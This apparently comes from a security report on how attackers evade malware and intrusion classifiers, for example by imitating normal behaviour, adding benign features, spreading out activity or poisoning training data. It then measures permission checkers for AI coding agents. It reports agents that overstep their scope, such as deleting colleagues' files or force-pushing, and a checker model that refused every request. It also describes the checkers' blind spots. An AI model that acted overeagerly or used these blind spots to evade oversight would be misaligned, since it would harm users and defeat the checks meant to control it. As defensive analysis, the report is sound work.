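A published miss rate is an average over the attacks in a test set. An attacker who adapts looks for one version that passes and then reuses it. Suppose a gate blocks 99% of the possible variants of a malicious program, and each variant's result is independent. An attacker who tries three variants has about a 3% chance of getting one through, and one who tries 300 has about a 95% chance. If she then sends the successful variant to 1,000 computers with the same gate, all 1,000 attacks pass, although the published miss rate is still 1%.

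Lowering the blocking threshold helps only while disguised attacks still score higher than most legitimate actions. Once an attack scores the same as legitimate actions, any threshold that blocks it also blocks them. Choosing the threshold at random, as game theory sometimes recommends, does not help then either.

### Imitating normal behaviour

Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, studied how to evade pH, a Linux extension that slows down a program when its system calls depart from a stored profile. They assumed that the attacker knows how pH works and can guess most of the profile, because a program behaves much the same on similar computers. They also assumed that the attacker has already taken over a running program through a flaw, a step that often causes no unusual system call.

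The method compares the set of all system call sequences that pH accepts as normal with the set of all sequences that do the harm the attacker wants, with any number of harmless calls in between. Any sequence in both sets is an attack that pH cannot detect, and a program can search for one. The overlap is often large because almost any system call can serve as harmless filler.

Wagner and Soto tried to disguise a published attack on a file-transfer server as normal behaviour. At first this was impossible, because the attack used three system calls that never appeared in the server's profile. But an attacker could add an administrator account to the computer without those three calls. The search then found a sequence of 135 calls, eight of which do the damage. The sequence contains no anomalies, so it would pass whatever threshold the administrator had set.

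The researchers checked the disguised attack's sequence with a related, stricter detector but did not run the attack. They tested only one attack on one server program. The result shows that the weakness exists, but not how often attackers could use it.

pH is vulnerable partly because it records which calls a program makes but not their details, so opening a library to read it looks the same as opening the password file to change it. Wagner and Soto recommended checking such details and keeping the profile of normal behaviour as small as possible. This makes imitation harder, but it probably also causes more false blocks when legitimate programs do something new. Later detectors also checked the program's internal state at each call. *Automating Mimicry Attacks Using Static Binary Analysis*, by Kruegel, Kirda and colleagues, presented a technique for evading those as well.

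Attackers have more difficulty imitating legitimate software when the classifier measures the harm itself. Ransomware can match the timing of a backup program, but it still has to replace the victim's files with encrypted data.

### Adding harmless content

Many malware classifiers judge a file without running it. They list its features, such as the system functions it uses or the text it contains, and combine them into a score. An attacker usually can't remove the features the malware needs to work, but can add others.

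In the simplest classifiers, each feature adds points to the score or subtracts them. Suppose a gate blocks files scoring 2 or more, and the suspicious functions in a malicious file add up to 6 points. If each feature typical of legitimate software subtracts half a point, an attacker can add nine of them to bring the score down to 1.5. The file then passes with every suspicious function still in it.

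Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, show that many neural networks for malware detection have the same weakness, because their first layer also adds up the contributions of all features. They trace the attack back more than 20 years, to spammers who got past filters by adding words common in legitimate mail. Researchers later added content to malicious PDF files and lowered their scores on the detector PDFrate from nearly 100% to a median of about 33%. Others evaded the classifier that Chrome used at the time to recognise phishing pages.

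### How a remedy for false blocks helped attackers

In July 2019 the Australian security company Skylight Cyber published a way to get most malware past Cylance PROTECT, an antivirus product based on a neural network. *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) explains that the product calculated 7,000 feature values for each file and turned them into a score from −1,000 (most malicious) to +1,000 (most harmless).

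A second model compared the file with a few dozen families of programs and overruled this score with a fixed verdict if the file was similar enough to one of them. Skylight Cyber guessed that Cylance had added this model quickly to correct the main model's mistakes. The analyst firm KuppingerCole also supposed that it was meant to reduce false positives.

One of the exempt families was a popular online game. The researchers decided that disguising malware as the game would be too difficult, because the second model compared thousands of features. But they suspected that Cylance had also retrained the main model to classify the game correctly, and that it had learned to treat text from the game as a sign of harmless software. When they added such text to a known hacking tool, the main model's score rose from −852 to +999. The exemption never applied, but the researchers had used the list of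 exempt programs to find a weakness in the main model.

The same addition worked on all ten of the most common malicious programs of May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger sample of 384. CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) puts the reported success rate at about 85% and Cylance's own figure at 50%, and concludes that an attacker would need little effort either way. A stricter threshold would not have helped, because almost no legitimate file can score higher than +999.

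According to *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'* (Loeb, 2019), Skylight Cyber did not warn Cylance before publishing its bypass. Three days later, Cylance released a fix that added checks for manipulated features, strengthened the model against features with too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to tamper with. The CERT Coordination Center expected that attackers could still evade the model through the remaining features, and advised vendors to keep using signatures and rules alongside machine learning. In September 2019, Skylight Cyber wrote that its bypass still worked on Cylance's home edition.

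If Skylight Cyber's guess is right, training on the exempt programs created the weakness, although KuppingerCole argued that sufficient training might have made the exemptions unnecessary. When a vendor corrects a false block by training the model to treat similar files as harmless, attackers can make malware resemble those files. Exempting only the exact file, identified by its cryptographic hash, avoids this because any added text changes the hash, but the vendor then has to renew the exemption each time the game is updated.

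### Spreading activity out

A single odd event rarely proves an attack, so many systems act only when the number of suspicious events in a given period, or among a set number of recent actions, reaches a limit. An attacker who stays just below the limit can continue indefinitely. Wagner and Soto discuss a detector that raises an alarm only when at least six of the last 20 short sequences of system calls are unfamiliar, so an intruder can cause up to five in any 20 without triggering it.

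An attacker can shorten the delays that pH imposes on a program's system calls by spacing out the anomalous ones. With 12 anomalies among the last 128 calls, each further call waits nearly three minutes. If the same 12 anomalies come at least 128 calls apart, each call waits only 0.08 seconds, and the 12 anomalies delay the attacker by about two minutes in total.

If a gate stops any program that rewrites 50 documents within an hour, ransomware that rewrites 49 an hour can encrypt 20,000 documents in 17 days. The limit still helps the defender, because the victim has more than two weeks to notice. A limit of 200 a day would stretch the attack to about 100 days. But an accountant who updates 30 spreadsheets an hour, well under the hourly limit, would reach the daily one during the seventh hour of work.

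Attackers can also spread activity over several processes. Wagner and Soto point out that most detectors separately monitor a program and the copy it starts, so an attacker can divide the harmful steps between them. A gate that counts activity by user account would catch this, but it would also add up the activity of unrelated legitimate programs.

### Evasion of current malware classifiers

Košťál and Jureček (2026), in *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, used five existing tools that automatically alter Windows malware until a classifier accepts it. Most of the changes add material to the file, such as unused sections or content from legitimate programs. Košťál and Jureček measured success against a classifier trained on the 2018 version of EMBER, a long-standing standard dataset.

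| Malware collection | Files the classifier detected before alteration | Detected files that passed after alteration |
|---|---|---|
| Sorted by family | 18,750 of 44,607 (42%) | 18,441 (98%) |
| Sorted by type | 25,204 of 34,327 (73%) | 23,239 (92%) |

The classifier was already weak on unaltered files. The EMBER paper reported that its original model detected about 93% of malware at a false-positive rate below 0.1%, the limit Košťál and Jureček also aimed for.

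Newer defences did much better. The tools rarely succeeded against a classifier trained on EMBER2024, which contains files from 2023 and 2024, and most of ten leading antivirus products also resisted them. Some less prominent products were highly vulnerable. Košťál and Jureček did not check whether the altered files still worked, so some of the files that evaded detection may have been broken.

Commercial products usually combine several detectors. To test such a combination, Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026) built a three-layer system in *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*. The system first checks for signatures, which are byte patterns of known malware. One model then examines the file, and another examines what the program does in an emulator. The emulator takes about eight seconds per file, so the team also built faster versions that used it only when the file model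 was unsure. These versions immediately allowed any file to which that model gave a low enough score.

Researchers altered 700 malware samples by adding content, much of it from legitimate programs, and set each system to a false-positive rate of about 1%. The version that was fastest to train still caught about 96% of ordinary malware. It was among the least robust under attack, because files that fooled the file model never reached the emulator. Its behaviour model had also been trained on far fewer examples and stopped almost none of the altered files that reached it. The slowest version, which sent every file that the first two layers had not blocked to the emulator, was the most robust in nearly all tests, but it took at least four seconds per file on average.

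The signatures stopped about 75% of the attacks on the slowest version when the attacker did not know the signatures, and about 25% when she did. Ponte and colleagues did not try to fool the behaviour model directly, so a determined attacker could probably do better than these results suggest.

### Corrupting what the gate learns

If a classifier keeps learning from new data, an attacker can supply some of that data. In the *WAPP* study of web firewalls, the rules for a username field began to fail when malicious requests made up 0.2% of the traffic they learned from, or about two requests among 990 legitimate ones. At that level, the rules admitted 17% of the test attacks on average. They admitted half of the attacks with about five malicious requests and all of them with about ten.

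The poisoned rules did not block any of the legitimate test usernames. Nobody would have complained, so the operator would have had no sign that anything was wrong.

Attackers need very few requests to corrupt the rules, because the rules list the characters that a field may contain and malicious requests can add characters to that list. The most effective countermeasure in the study adds a special character to the list only if it appears in at least 90% of the field's values. Simulated attackers spread their requests over 60 internet addresses and more than 12 hours to look like ordinary users. The characters they tried to add still appeared in at most half of the values, and none of their test attacks got through.

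The countermeasure also blocks legitimate users. With the filter on, the rules refused 12 of 15 legitimate usernames and every legitimate comment in a free-text field. In another test, they refused "Great product, arrived on time!" because of its comma and exclamation mark. In a test with 43 usernames, lowering the required share of values from 90% to 10% removed the false blocks, and the rules still stopped all 13 real attacks. But an attacker would then need to put her character into only a tenth of the values.

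Attackers can also corrupt a malware classifier's training data when the vendor uses another classifier to label it. Altered malware that fools the labelling classifier enters the data as harmless software. Košťál and Jureček simulated this by adding mislabelled files equal to 0.5% of the training data. The share of altered malware that passed the retrained classifier rose from 26.1% to 92.8%. The classifier's F1 score on ordinary files was 0.996 both before and after, so a routine test would not have revealed the damage.

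### Provoking false blocks

An attacker may also want the gate to block actions so that a victim can't work. Begovic and colleagues guard against this by keeping critical services, such as databases and backups, outside the SELinux domain that their ransomware gate controls.

If the classifier isn't allowed to block a database program, an attacker who takes over that program can encrypt everything it has permission to write to. An administrator therefore has to decide, for each service, whether to risk an attacker provoking a block or to risk missing an attack. Services exempt from blocking need other defences, such as separate backups.

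An attacker can still block every program inside the domain at once by running something that looks like ransomware. She gains little by doing this on a personal laptop, because malware running under the owner's account could delete the owner's files anyway. On a shared server, however, one user could stop everyone else's programs in the domain from saving.

Attackers can also provoke false blocks to prepare for a real attack. If the classifier keeps stopping legitimate work, its owner may switch it to audit mode, which logs actions without blocking them. The attacker can then carry out the attack.

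In some settings an attacker can make a classifier block legitimate items without having access to the victim's computer. Microsoft did not suggest that anyone caused the Gmail incident of April 2025 on purpose, but spammers might deliberately cause a similar error by closely copying a company's invoices, so that the real ones get marked as spam.

Attackers can also overload a gate by sending it files that are slow to check. In Ponte and colleagues' system, altered malware that passes the early layers goes to an emulator, which takes about 30 times as long as extracting a file's features for the second layer. At eight seconds per file, about 10,800 files would occupy one emulator for a day. If the gate allows files when results are late, later files would run without the emulator's check. Ponte and colleagues have not tested such an attack but plan to.

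### Scores that additions cannot lower

Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, proposed a classifier that resists added content by design. Write x ≤ x′ if every feature value in file x′ is at least as high as in file x. The classifier f is monotone if

x ≤ x′ implies f(x) ≤ f(x′)

An attacker who can only raise feature values can therefore never lower the score.

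The guarantee depends on choosing the right features. Incer and colleagues kept the list of functions a program imports, for example, because malware can easily import more functions but can't easily do without the ones it uses. They dropped the internet addresses a program contacts, since an attacker can change those at will. They kept eight of the 13 feature categories, some only in part.

Incer and colleagues trained and tested the classifier on more than a million programs. It detected 62% of malware at a false-positive rate of 1%, about 13% less than an ordinary classifier that used all the features. They call this loss the cost of security. A gate that blocks programs across a whole company needs a false-positive rate far below 1%, and the loss may be different at that rate.

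Some loss of accuracy is hard to avoid, because evidence that a file is harmless can't count in its favour if an attacker can add the same evidence to malware. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) shows that, after a suitable transformation of its features, every robust classifier is equivalent to a monotone one, meaning one whose malware score never falls when features are added. Microsoft has also described monotone models, which it says attackers could evade only by removing malicious features.

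Newer designs resist evasion better. For each internal measurement, Herzog and colleagues' classifier for Android apps keeps only the highest value that any feature produces instead of adding the values up, so extra harmless features cannot dilute a suspicious one. It can also use features that were not in its training data, which matters because 85% of the distinct features in the test period had not appeared in the training year. None of five attack families evaded it over a 30-month test period, and under attack it had the highest F1 score of all the detectors tested. The attacks could only add content, so the result does not cover attackers who remove or disguise parts of the malware.

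Monotone classifiers may make it easier for attackers to get legitimate files blocked. If an attacker manages to add suspicious content to a legitimate file, its score can only rise, and no harmless content in the file can offset that. Incer and colleagues assumed that attackers have little reason to do this. That assumption is weaker when the classifier blocks programs, because an attacker can benefit from stopping a competitor's program.

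### Hiding the score and limiting attempts

Skylight Cyber learned how Cylance scored files from the product's detailed logs, and could run the scoring code on its own computer. A vendor can make this harder by showing only the verdict and running the model in the cloud, but some of the tools Košťál and Jureček used need only that verdict. Attackers can also practise on a substitute model, as Ponte and colleagues did when they simulated an attacker with no inside knowledge. Their attacks carried over to the real system more often when the attacker knew more about it, so secrecy helps, but not enough to rely on. Secrecy also hides the reason for a false block from the people who have to correct it, and analysts trust unexplained alarms less.

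Limits on repeated attempts reduce how many variants an attacker can test. In the example at the start of this section, a limit of three attempts would cut the attacker's chance of success from 95% to 3%. Slow checks have a similar effect. Ponte and colleagues did not optimise attacks against their complete system because every attempt would have to wait for the emulator. At their limit of 500 attempts per file, this would take a little over an hour per file, which is too slow for a study with hundreds of files and 37 systems, but a criminal with one file can easily wait that long.

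Query limits don't work if the attacker has the whole product on her own computer, and otherwise she can often get around them by opening new accounts. They also affect software developers, who may submit dozens of slightly different versions of a program in a day, much as someone testing malware variants would.

### Retraining on evasive files

A vendor can add correctly labelled samples of altered malware to the training data. In Košťál and Jureček's experiments, this made the classifiers better at catching altered files. On the collection sorted by family, however, the classifier became worse than before once a fifth of the added files were mislabelled. On the more varied collection sorted by type, training still helped at that error rate. Someone therefore has to check the labels with something other than the classifier the files were built to fool.

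Retraining mainly helps the model recognise the alterations in its training data, and attackers can look for new ones. Each new model can also block legitimate programs that the old one allowed, so the vendor has to repeat the audit and the staged release.

### Facts that are expensive to forge

Attackers find it harder to manipulate decisions that depend on facts outside the file or behaviour being classified. An attacker can strip a publisher's digital signature from a program but can't easily get malware signed by a trusted company. A monotone classifier can therefore safely let a valid signature lower the score.

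Some of the evidence a firewall learns from is easier to fake. The firewall in the *WAPP* study learns a rule only after at least 50 different addresses have sent requests over at least 12 hours, and the simulated attackers met both conditions. Criminals can get large numbers of addresses, and waiting takes them little effort.

The operating system's records are harder to forge, since an attacker has to take over an account to benefit from its permissions. Begovic and colleagues' gate used these records when it let one user encrypt her own documents with OpenSSL and refused another user.

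Relying on signatures shifts false blocks onto small developers and companies that write their own tools, as happens with Smart App Control. It also gives attackers a reason to steal a publisher's signing key, because malware signed with that key will get past a system that trusts the signature.

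## How well do classifiers that approve AI agents' commands work?

A coding agent is an AI agent that writes and runs software for a developer. It proposes one action at a time, such as reading a file or running a command, and a program on the developer's computer carries it out. Several such programs now send the riskier actions to a permission checker, a model that approves or blocks them on the developer's behalf.

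Unlike an antivirus classifier, a permission checker has to judge what the user authorised, because the command alone doesn't show whether it will help or do harm. For example, deleting a branch, which is a separate line of work in a code repository, is helpful if the user wanted it gone and damaging if a colleague was still working on it.

### Why developers stopped reading the prompts

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users for permission before running a command or changing a file. Users approved 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%.

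Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval but only 3% of the individual actions, so they may well have read the plans more closely. A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, though, because most of the requests are harmless.

In June 2026, about half of active command-line users had also written a rule approving some shell commands in advance, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off. Similarly, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) found in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that a sizeable minority of OpenAI's staff had given the company's coding agent, Codex, far too broad approval to run commands.

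AI agents can do damage even without an attacker. Anthropic keeps an internal log of cases in which its agent misread an instruction and deleted branches on a shared server, or tried to change the structure of a production database. The company calls this overeager behaviour, in which the agent is trying to finish the task but goes beyond what the user would approve.

### How auto mode reaches a decision

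Anthropic's answer is auto mode, in which a classifier takes over most approvals. A proposed action goes through these steps:

1. Fixed rules apply first. A deny rule blocks the action and a narrow allow rule, for example for one test command, lets it run. Auto mode suspends allow rules broad enough to permit any code.
2. Read-only actions and most edits to files in the project folder run without a classifier check. Anthropic's reasons are that routine coding should not have to wait and that users can review the edits in version control, which records every change.
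3. Nearly everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to a quick filter. This is a language model that answers only yes or no and has instructions to err towards blocking. If it sees no danger, the action runs.
4. If the quick filter flags the action, the model examines the same input again, this time reasoning step by step, and the result of this reasoning stage is final.

The prompt for both stages contains more than twenty block rules, a list of exceptions, and instructions for judging what the user has authorised. For example, a request to "clean up my branches" does not authorise deleting a whole batch of them. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, a user can clear most blocks by naming the exact action, but a separate set of hard-deny rules applies even if the user asks for the action.

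The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's instruction file and the agent's earlier commands. It does not receive the agent's explanations, because the agent could argue that a dangerous action was safe. It also does not receive the output of earlier commands, because a web page or file could contain an attacker's instructions. In Anthropic's tests, adding the explanations and outputs made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions. When it received only the commands, it missed the fewest, but it also blocked actions the user had plainly requested.

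A classifier that isn't shown command output can lack the information it needs to judge an action. For example, if the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that ID, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent found the job in a list or invented it.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the denial and an instruction to look for a safer approach in good faith. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If nobody was there to ask, the first version ended the run. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the action now stays blocked and the agent continues.

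With this design, a false block usually leads to just one retry. The two limits also catch different problems. At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, the classifier would make twenty false blocks in about 5,000 reviewed actions, and three unrelated errors in a row would almost never happen. Three in a row are much more likely when the classifier keeps misjudging the same kind of action. According to the documentation, missing information about the user's infrastructure usually causes repeated blocks.

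### Similar checkers at OpenAI and Qwen

*Auto Mode*, from the documentation for Alibaba's coding agent Qwen Code, describes almost the same sequence. Read-only tools and edits in the project folder pass, and a two-stage classifier handles the rest. Its quick stage takes about 300 milliseconds.

Codex normally runs actions in a sandbox that limits which files and networks they can reach, and a reviewing agent judges only requests to go beyond those limits. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

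The reviewer therefore blocked about 1% of the actions it judged but only 0.07% of all actions.

### The developer's own error rates

Anthropic measured auto mode on three sets of actions. The first contained tool calls (requests to run a command or use another tool) from its employees' ordinary work.

| Sample | Measure | Quick filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls | Legitimate actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
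| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage removed about 95% of the false blocks and more than doubled the misses. This can be a good trade when dangerous actions are rare. With b as the base rate and C_FP and C_FN as the costs of a false block and a miss, the reasoning stage lowers the expected cost at the measured rates when

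(1 − b) × 0.081 × C_FP > b × 0.104 × C_FN

If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false block, the reasoning stage is worth using as long as fewer than about one action in 130 is dangerous. If a miss is 10,000 times as bad, which is plausible when a false block only forces a retry, that figure falls to about one in 13,000. However, the quick filter alone would reach the limit of twenty blocks after about 235 legitimate actions, and the user would have to answer prompts again.

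The 17% is the least certain number in the table. It represents about nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected the cases from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The sample therefore omits dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which may also be the hardest for a classifier to detect.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. For example, a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, which is a proposed change to shared code). The classifier treated this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the code's shared history. Anthropic tried to fix this with different instructions, but the drawbacks of each version outweighed the gains.

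OpenAI's reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had also approved, and caught 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions. Because the developers constructed those actions, the 90.3% figure is a less reliable guide to misses in real sessions than Anthropic's small sample.

### People and the classifier on the same commands

Whether a 17% miss rate is acceptable depends on what the classifier replaces. Anthropic wrote that auto mode was a large improvement for people who had switched off all permission prompts, but "arguably a regression" for those who checked every action carefully.

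It later tested how carefully people check permission prompts. A research company recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. At one point in each session, it replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command.

| | Dangerous commands stopped |
|---|---|
| Testers | 143 of 1,053 (13.6%) |
| Auto mode classifier | 937 of 1,053 (89%) |

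The classifier stopped 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers stopped six that the classifier allowed. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate did not change.

The difference is large enough to be hard to dismiss, but the experiment favoured the classifier in two ways. The testers worked in a test environment, with nothing of their own at risk. The commands were also obviously dangerous, whereas the classifier is known to be weak at judging whether the user consented. Anthropic did not report how many harmless commands the classifier would have blocked in the experiment.

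Anthropic also compared real sessions with manual approval and in auto mode, all from May and June 2026 and all flagged by its safety systems. A model graded the harm in each. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Riskier work may have been more common in the manual group, because users chose the mode themselves and Anthropic recommends manual review for important changes to production systems.

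In a two-week test, the AI safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into recorded coding sessions. The classifier's miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it, mainly by giving it more information about the environment. Some of the attacks were new to Anthropic, so the improvement did not come only from recognising known examples.

Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, tested several agents against prompt injection (planted instructions), making 720 attempts against each. No attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, but on average only 0.09% succeeded against the same models with no checker. The agents themselves provided almost all of the protection, which made the checker's contribution hard to isolate in this test.

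Auto-review made more of a difference for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Attacks succeeded 19% of the time when the model had full access and 5.8% of the time with Auto-review, a reduction of about two thirds. OpenAI has since released a newer version of Auto-review.

### Independent tests with ambiguous requests

Researchers outside the companies found much higher miss rates. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) built the AmPermBench benchmark from 128 typical system administrators' requests to delete old branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or delete stored files. They varied how specific each request was, how many items it could cover, and whether it concerned a test system or a shared one.

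For each request, a fixed rule determined which items the agent was allowed to act on. For example, "Cancel my stale job for ticket 4812" covered the user's own jobs for that ticket in the environment named in the request, but not other people's jobs with nearly identical names.

Claude Code ran the requests in auto mode in April 2026 and attempted 253 actions that changed something. A language model labelled each action against the fixed rule. A person checked 50 of the labels and agreed with 44.

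| Actions | Out-of-scope actions missed | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| The 160 that the classifier reviewed | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| The 93 file edits that it did not review | 51 of 51 | 0 of 42 |

The middle row is the most worrying because the classifier blocked 30% of the out-of-scope actions it reviewed and 32% of the authorised ones. Its decisions on these tasks were practically unrelated to whether the user had authorised the action.

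The classifier did block more when the risk was higher. It missed 75% of the actions it should have blocked on shared systems, down from 88% on test systems, but its false blocks rose from 9% to 35%. Lowering the blocking threshold has the same effect without any better judgement of authorisation. Overall, the agent completed 32.8% of the tasks safely with auto mode and 29.7% with no permission checks.

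*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) repeated the 128 tasks in November 2026 with newer versions of Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, and calculated the labels directly from the fixed rules.

| Product | Out-of-scope actions missed | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
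| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |

Comparing the products from these rows is unfair, because each checker judged only the actions its own agent proposed, and the Codex agent proposed far more out-of-scope actions than the others. But none of the three checkers blocked out-of-scope actions significantly more often than authorised ones.

The agents also completed banking and messaging tasks that contained prompt injections, where the checkers blocked about 12% of authorised actions for Claude Code, 0.7% for Codex and 13% for Qwen Code. Even 0.7% is high for an agent that takes hundreds of actions in a row, because errors add up over a session.

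### Why the results are so far apart

Anthropic reported that its classifier missed 17% of dangerous actions, while Ji and colleagues measured 81% on the AmPermBench benchmark. They stress that the two numbers are not directly comparable. Anthropic's cases come from ordinary work, in which an agent occasionally goes too far. In AmPermBench, permitted and forbidden items are deliberately placed side by side, and many requests are worded vaguely. The miss rate for a given user will depend on how often their requests resemble those in the benchmark.

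Actions that skip the classifier explain a smaller part of the gap. The benchmark's simulated services kept their records in files inside the project folder, so an agent could change them with an ordinary edit, which auto mode allows without a check. Excluding these edits, the miss rate is still 70%. The exemption matters less in a typical software project, where an edit does nothing until someone runs or releases the code, but it is poorly suited to folders whose files directly control running systems.

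Yang and colleagues found a more important cause in the labels. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions in their test, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in the output of earlier commands. In one case, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The benchmark's rule allowed deleting only the user's own files, but the request didn't mention ownership. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files, and the checker approved.

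Arguably, this is not the classifier's error, since it had no way to know the rule. But the user's colleague has still lost his files, so the figure is a fair measure of the risk of a vague request. Anthropic's published instructions also tell the classifier to treat whatever the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. A classifier that followed them strictly would have blocked many of these deletions even without knowing who owned the files.

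Claude Code's checker also gave different results on repeated runs. When Yang and colleagues submitted the same 24 out-of-scope actions three times under the original requests, it missed 13, 10 and 16 of them.

### What happens when the user states the scope

To test their explanation, Yang and colleagues added one statement to each request and resubmitted the same recorded actions. The statement named the environment, owner and component that the agent could change, for example only Alex's login software files in the development environment, but did not list individual items.

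| Product | Missed, original request | Missed, scope stated | Blocked, original request | Blocked, scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell, which cannot be done by moving a threshold. The drop in Codex's false blocks is less certain than the other improvements because there were so few to begin with.

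More information about the items helped only when the scope was clear. The team tested nine models with the same checking procedure. Given the original requests, the models missed 58% of the out-of-scope actions, and 62% when they also received the output of earlier commands. For example, knowing that a file belongs to Maria doesn't help if no rule limits the agent to Alex's files. When the scope was stated, the models missed 9%, and only 2% when they also received the command output.

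That last step measures how much seeing command output helps the checker. A command to cancel a job often contains only the job's number, and the job's owner appears in the output of an earlier listing. When the models were told the scope but not shown the output, they missed 60% of the out-of-scope cancellations. When they were also shown the output, they missed 4%. Anthropic and Qwen both withhold the output, and Anthropic does so to protect the checker from planted instructions. These tests included no attacks on the checker, so they don't measure how much protection withholding the output provides.

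Codex's remaining errors arose instead because its reviewer considers both how well the user has authorised an action and how much harm it could do. In one run with the scope stated, the reviewer gave 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions a low authorisation rating. It blocked all 46 of those that it also rated high-risk, but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk, mostly because it considered the effect small or reversible. An organisation that wants its limits respected would have to make the reviewer block unauthorised actions whatever their risk.

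Stating the scope helped the agents even more than it helped the checkers. In a rerun of all 128 tasks with the added statements, none of the three agents proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. With the original requests, 13 of Claude Code's tasks, 24 of Qwen Code's and 54 of Codex's had ended with out-of-scope changes.

These are best-case results because the researchers took the statements from the benchmark's answer key, so they were complete and correct. Nobody has tested partial or mistaken ones. Real users would have to know which limits they want and remember to write them down. In Claude Code, they can do this in the project's instruction file, in settings that describe trusted servers and repositories, or in the conversation. Anthropic's documentation warns that a limit stated only in conversation can disappear when Claude Code shortens a long session's history, and recommends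 a fixed deny rule for any limit that must hold.

### A stronger checker that refused to answer

One way to try to improve a weak checker is to use a better model. Trębacz and colleagues reported that, in OpenAI's own tests, more powerful models were better at recognising both risk and the user's intent. Yang and colleagues tried a stronger model from the same vendor, sending it the recorded requests unchanged.

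| Product | Default checker model | Missed | Stronger model | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Luna | 77 of 84 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 82 of 84 |
| Qwen Code | Qwen 3.7 Max | 25 of 35 | Qwen3.8-2.4T | 26 of 35 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 5 | 10 of 24 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 1 of 24 |

The stronger models from OpenAI and Qwen did no better, as one would expect if the problem is a missing rule. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all 197 requests that reached the reasoning stage. Claude Code blocks an action when its checker gives no verdict, so every refusal became a block, which made the model appear to have solved the problem.

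The rise in false blocks revealed that the reasoning stage was not working. Of 224 authorised actions from the prompt-injection tasks, the number blocked rose from 23 to 134 (10% to 60%). Without the reasoning stage, the quick filter made every decision, and it is meant to be overcautious because a more careful check normally follows it. Someone who looked only at misses would have concluded that the new model caught 96% of out-of-scope actions.

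Blocking is a defensible fallback here because a coding agent can usually wait or try something else, while an unchecked command may be impossible to undo. However, the user may not realise that the checker has stopped working. According to Anthropic's documentation, a refusal by a separate safety check produces a message in the conversation, but not the usual notification or an entry in the list of blocked actions. Such blocks also don't count towards the limits of three and twenty, so they don't trigger the handover to the user.

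As a partial remedy, in sessions where Anthropic's servers do the checking, Claude Code can stop the agent's turn after ten responses in a row without a verdict. A developer who replaces the model in a permission checker should still count refusals separately and measure false blocks on ordinary work before relying on the new model.

### Many narrow rules in place of one broad judgement

A checker can test an action against a list of specific rules, such as "permanently deletes data" or "reads passwords or keys", instead of judging whether the action is acceptable overall. Since September 2026, several companies have sold decision models for this purpose. These models take a set of questions and return a probability for each. They are fast and cheap because they don't write any text.

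Beno (2026), in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, compared 22 decision models and two general-purpose models for a product of his company, Agent Approve. He used 2,643 synthetic tool calls and focused on 23 rules that can lead to a block or a question to the user. On the test portion, the eight leading models recognised 85–90% of the hazards when given one-sentence descriptions of the rules. For each rule, they wrongly flagged 1.2–2.7% of the actions that did not break it, but they interrupted 12–32% of harmless actions.

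One wrong answer across the 23 rules is enough to interrupt an action, so small error rates add up across rules as they do across a session. If each rule had an independent error rate of 2.5%, about 44% of harmless actions would be interrupted. The model Jev 1.14 had about that error rate per rule but interrupted 30.6% of harmless actions, because its errors were partly concentrated on the same actions.

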